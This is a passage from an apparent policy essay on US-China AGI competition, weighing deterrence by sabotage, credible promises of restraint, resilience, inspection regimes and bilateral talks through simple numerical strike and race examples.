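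Defenders of the idea have answered some of these points. Delaney observes that vague threats can still deter, and that a state could begin with minor sabotage, which would show its rival where the limits were and leave time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states could never trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They think states would feel pressure to stop a leading rival whether or not anyone made this a doctrine.

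### Promising restraint

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to show restraint in using new capabilities, so that others do not expect it to subjugate them. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so he thinks no single moment would let one state impose its will on the rest. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts also see the contest as gradual.

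Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, and that leaders who expected a sudden breakthrough might still act rashly. He also proposes investing enough in AI to avoid falling behind. A rival could mistake that investment for a rush, especially if it could not see what the money was for.

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other states' survival, and they identify two problems. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that the penalty for breaking the promise, such as damage to the country's reputation, may matter little once AGI has made the country far more powerful. The second, the type shift problem, is that the country's intentions can change, either because new leaders take office or because the prospect of dominance changes what the current leaders want.

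Even so, a promise may not have to be very convincing. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AI can bring decisive superiority, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. In the strike example, suppose B expects the loss in a year and is certain of the first two points. A then has to persuade B that the chance of A showing restraint is at least 37 per cent. If B instead gives each of the first two points a probability of 90 per cent, a 22 per cent chance of restraint is enough.

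Some measures would go beyond promises. Patell and Guest discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival. The most powerful versions depend on technology that does not yet exist. Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that govern how American AI models behave. Delaney raises a similar idea but doubts that Washington would accept such limits.

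### Making an attack less useful

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They present this as a way to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

In the strike example, resilience reduces B's chance of success. If protection lowered that chance from 100 to 60 per cent, B would not strike even if it expected the loss in a year. Unlike a promise, protection works even if B does not trust A, and it works whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually. Mazarr makes resilience central to his own strategy. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be a core part of how a country competes in AI, so it may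 be worth paying for even if nobody attacks.

The main drawback is that the rival may strike before the protection is ready. Suppose B expects the loss in five years and learns that, in two years, A's defences will halve the chance that a strike succeeds. Without the new defences, B would do best to wait until closer to the fifth year, and might change its mind in the meantime. With the defences on the way, B gains 18 by striking early and would lose 15 by striking after they were complete. A state might therefore do better to build its defences before its rival becomes afraid, which it has time to do if the rival is sceptical.

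Resilience also conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which works only if programmes remain vulnerable. If A's programme were well protected, A could rush without fearing an attack, which would lower the risk of war but raise the risk of accidents and domination. If A also hid its facilities, B would find it harder to tell whether A was rushing, and might rush in the mistaken belief that A was.

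Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections to verify it. They think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to examine each state's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military AI recognisable. Such standards might reassure B about A's weapons, but they would not show how close A's laboratories were to AGI.

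### Would it help to persuade a sceptical rival?

A has a selfish reason to leave B sceptical. In the prize example, A gains 17.2 more if B expects the payoff in year 10 than if B also expects it in year 5, because A can launch a year later at a lower cost. But B's late discovery of the truth might lead to war. If A would lose 100 in that war, a chance of about 17 per cent that it happens would cancel the gain.

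If A is right about AGI, B will probably notice eventually, so the choice is between persuading B early and letting it find out late. Early persuasion could start a race, which raises the risk of an accident. But it also gives B time to catch up or negotiate, so B has less reason to strike. It could even make mutual restraint possible, because once B expected AGI soon, it could credibly threaten to accelerate if A broke an agreement.

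If A is wrong, persuading B only does harm. Suppose A convinces B that the prize will arrive in year 5, but it arrives in year 15. The two race, and the leader launches in year 2.62 and loses 21.2. If B had kept its original view that the prize would arrive in year 15, A would have launched in year 4 and gained 1.5.

Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Keeping leaders ignorant of powerful AI seems irresponsible, yet the leaders who take it most seriously may be the most willing to attack. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the 2025 collection, argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do. She suggests that a faster and more open race could give states a shared understanding of the risks. Brundage regards speed itself as the danger. Kreps's argument would support persuading B only if racing states remained open with each other. However,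 a state about to win has good reason to be secretive.

Much depends on which of three separate claims B comes to believe: that AGI is near, that the first state to build it will rule the world, or that hasty development could kill everyone. The second gives B a reason to attack or race. The third gives it a reason to seek an agreement, though B may also want to stop A by force if A refuses to slow down. The RAND exercise supports this, since participants who emphasised safety were readier to make concessions. An American official who wanted to make both countries safer would therefore tell Beijing when AGI is expected and how dangerous it could be, would do so before the United States was close to finishing, and would avoid boasting about the prize, which would make both countries less safe.

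American leaders have often talked about the prize. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite a congressional advisory commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, and urge Washington to avoid provoking it.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

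Trump and Xi agreed at their November 2026 summit in Shenzhen that people should keep control of military AI, according to VOA. If both sides honour the agreement, it could reduce the danger that a machine starts or escalates a war. But it does not limit how fast either side develops AI or give either a reason to trust the other with AGI, so the commitment problem remains.

Some Chinese scholars want the talks to cover more. Tsinghua CISS, a research institute in Beijing, argues that AI safety should become an important topic in high-level meetings because instability that AI causes in one country can spread quickly to others. An accident that would hurt both sides is also the easiest danger to discuss, since neither gains from it.

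The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a slower pace and reported slowdowns at their own companies. Patell and Guest's work on costly signals suggests that Beijing might find these slowdowns more credible than a speech. But a company can speed up again at any time, and it cannot make promises for the US government.

Chinese experts at the Hong Kong forum in December rejected the companies' calls to slow down. This does not show that China is rushing, because a country that puts adoption first would also object to a pause. But American officials could easily mistake the refusal for proof of a Chinese crash programme. They might then start rushing alone, taking on all the risks of a race even though China was not racing.
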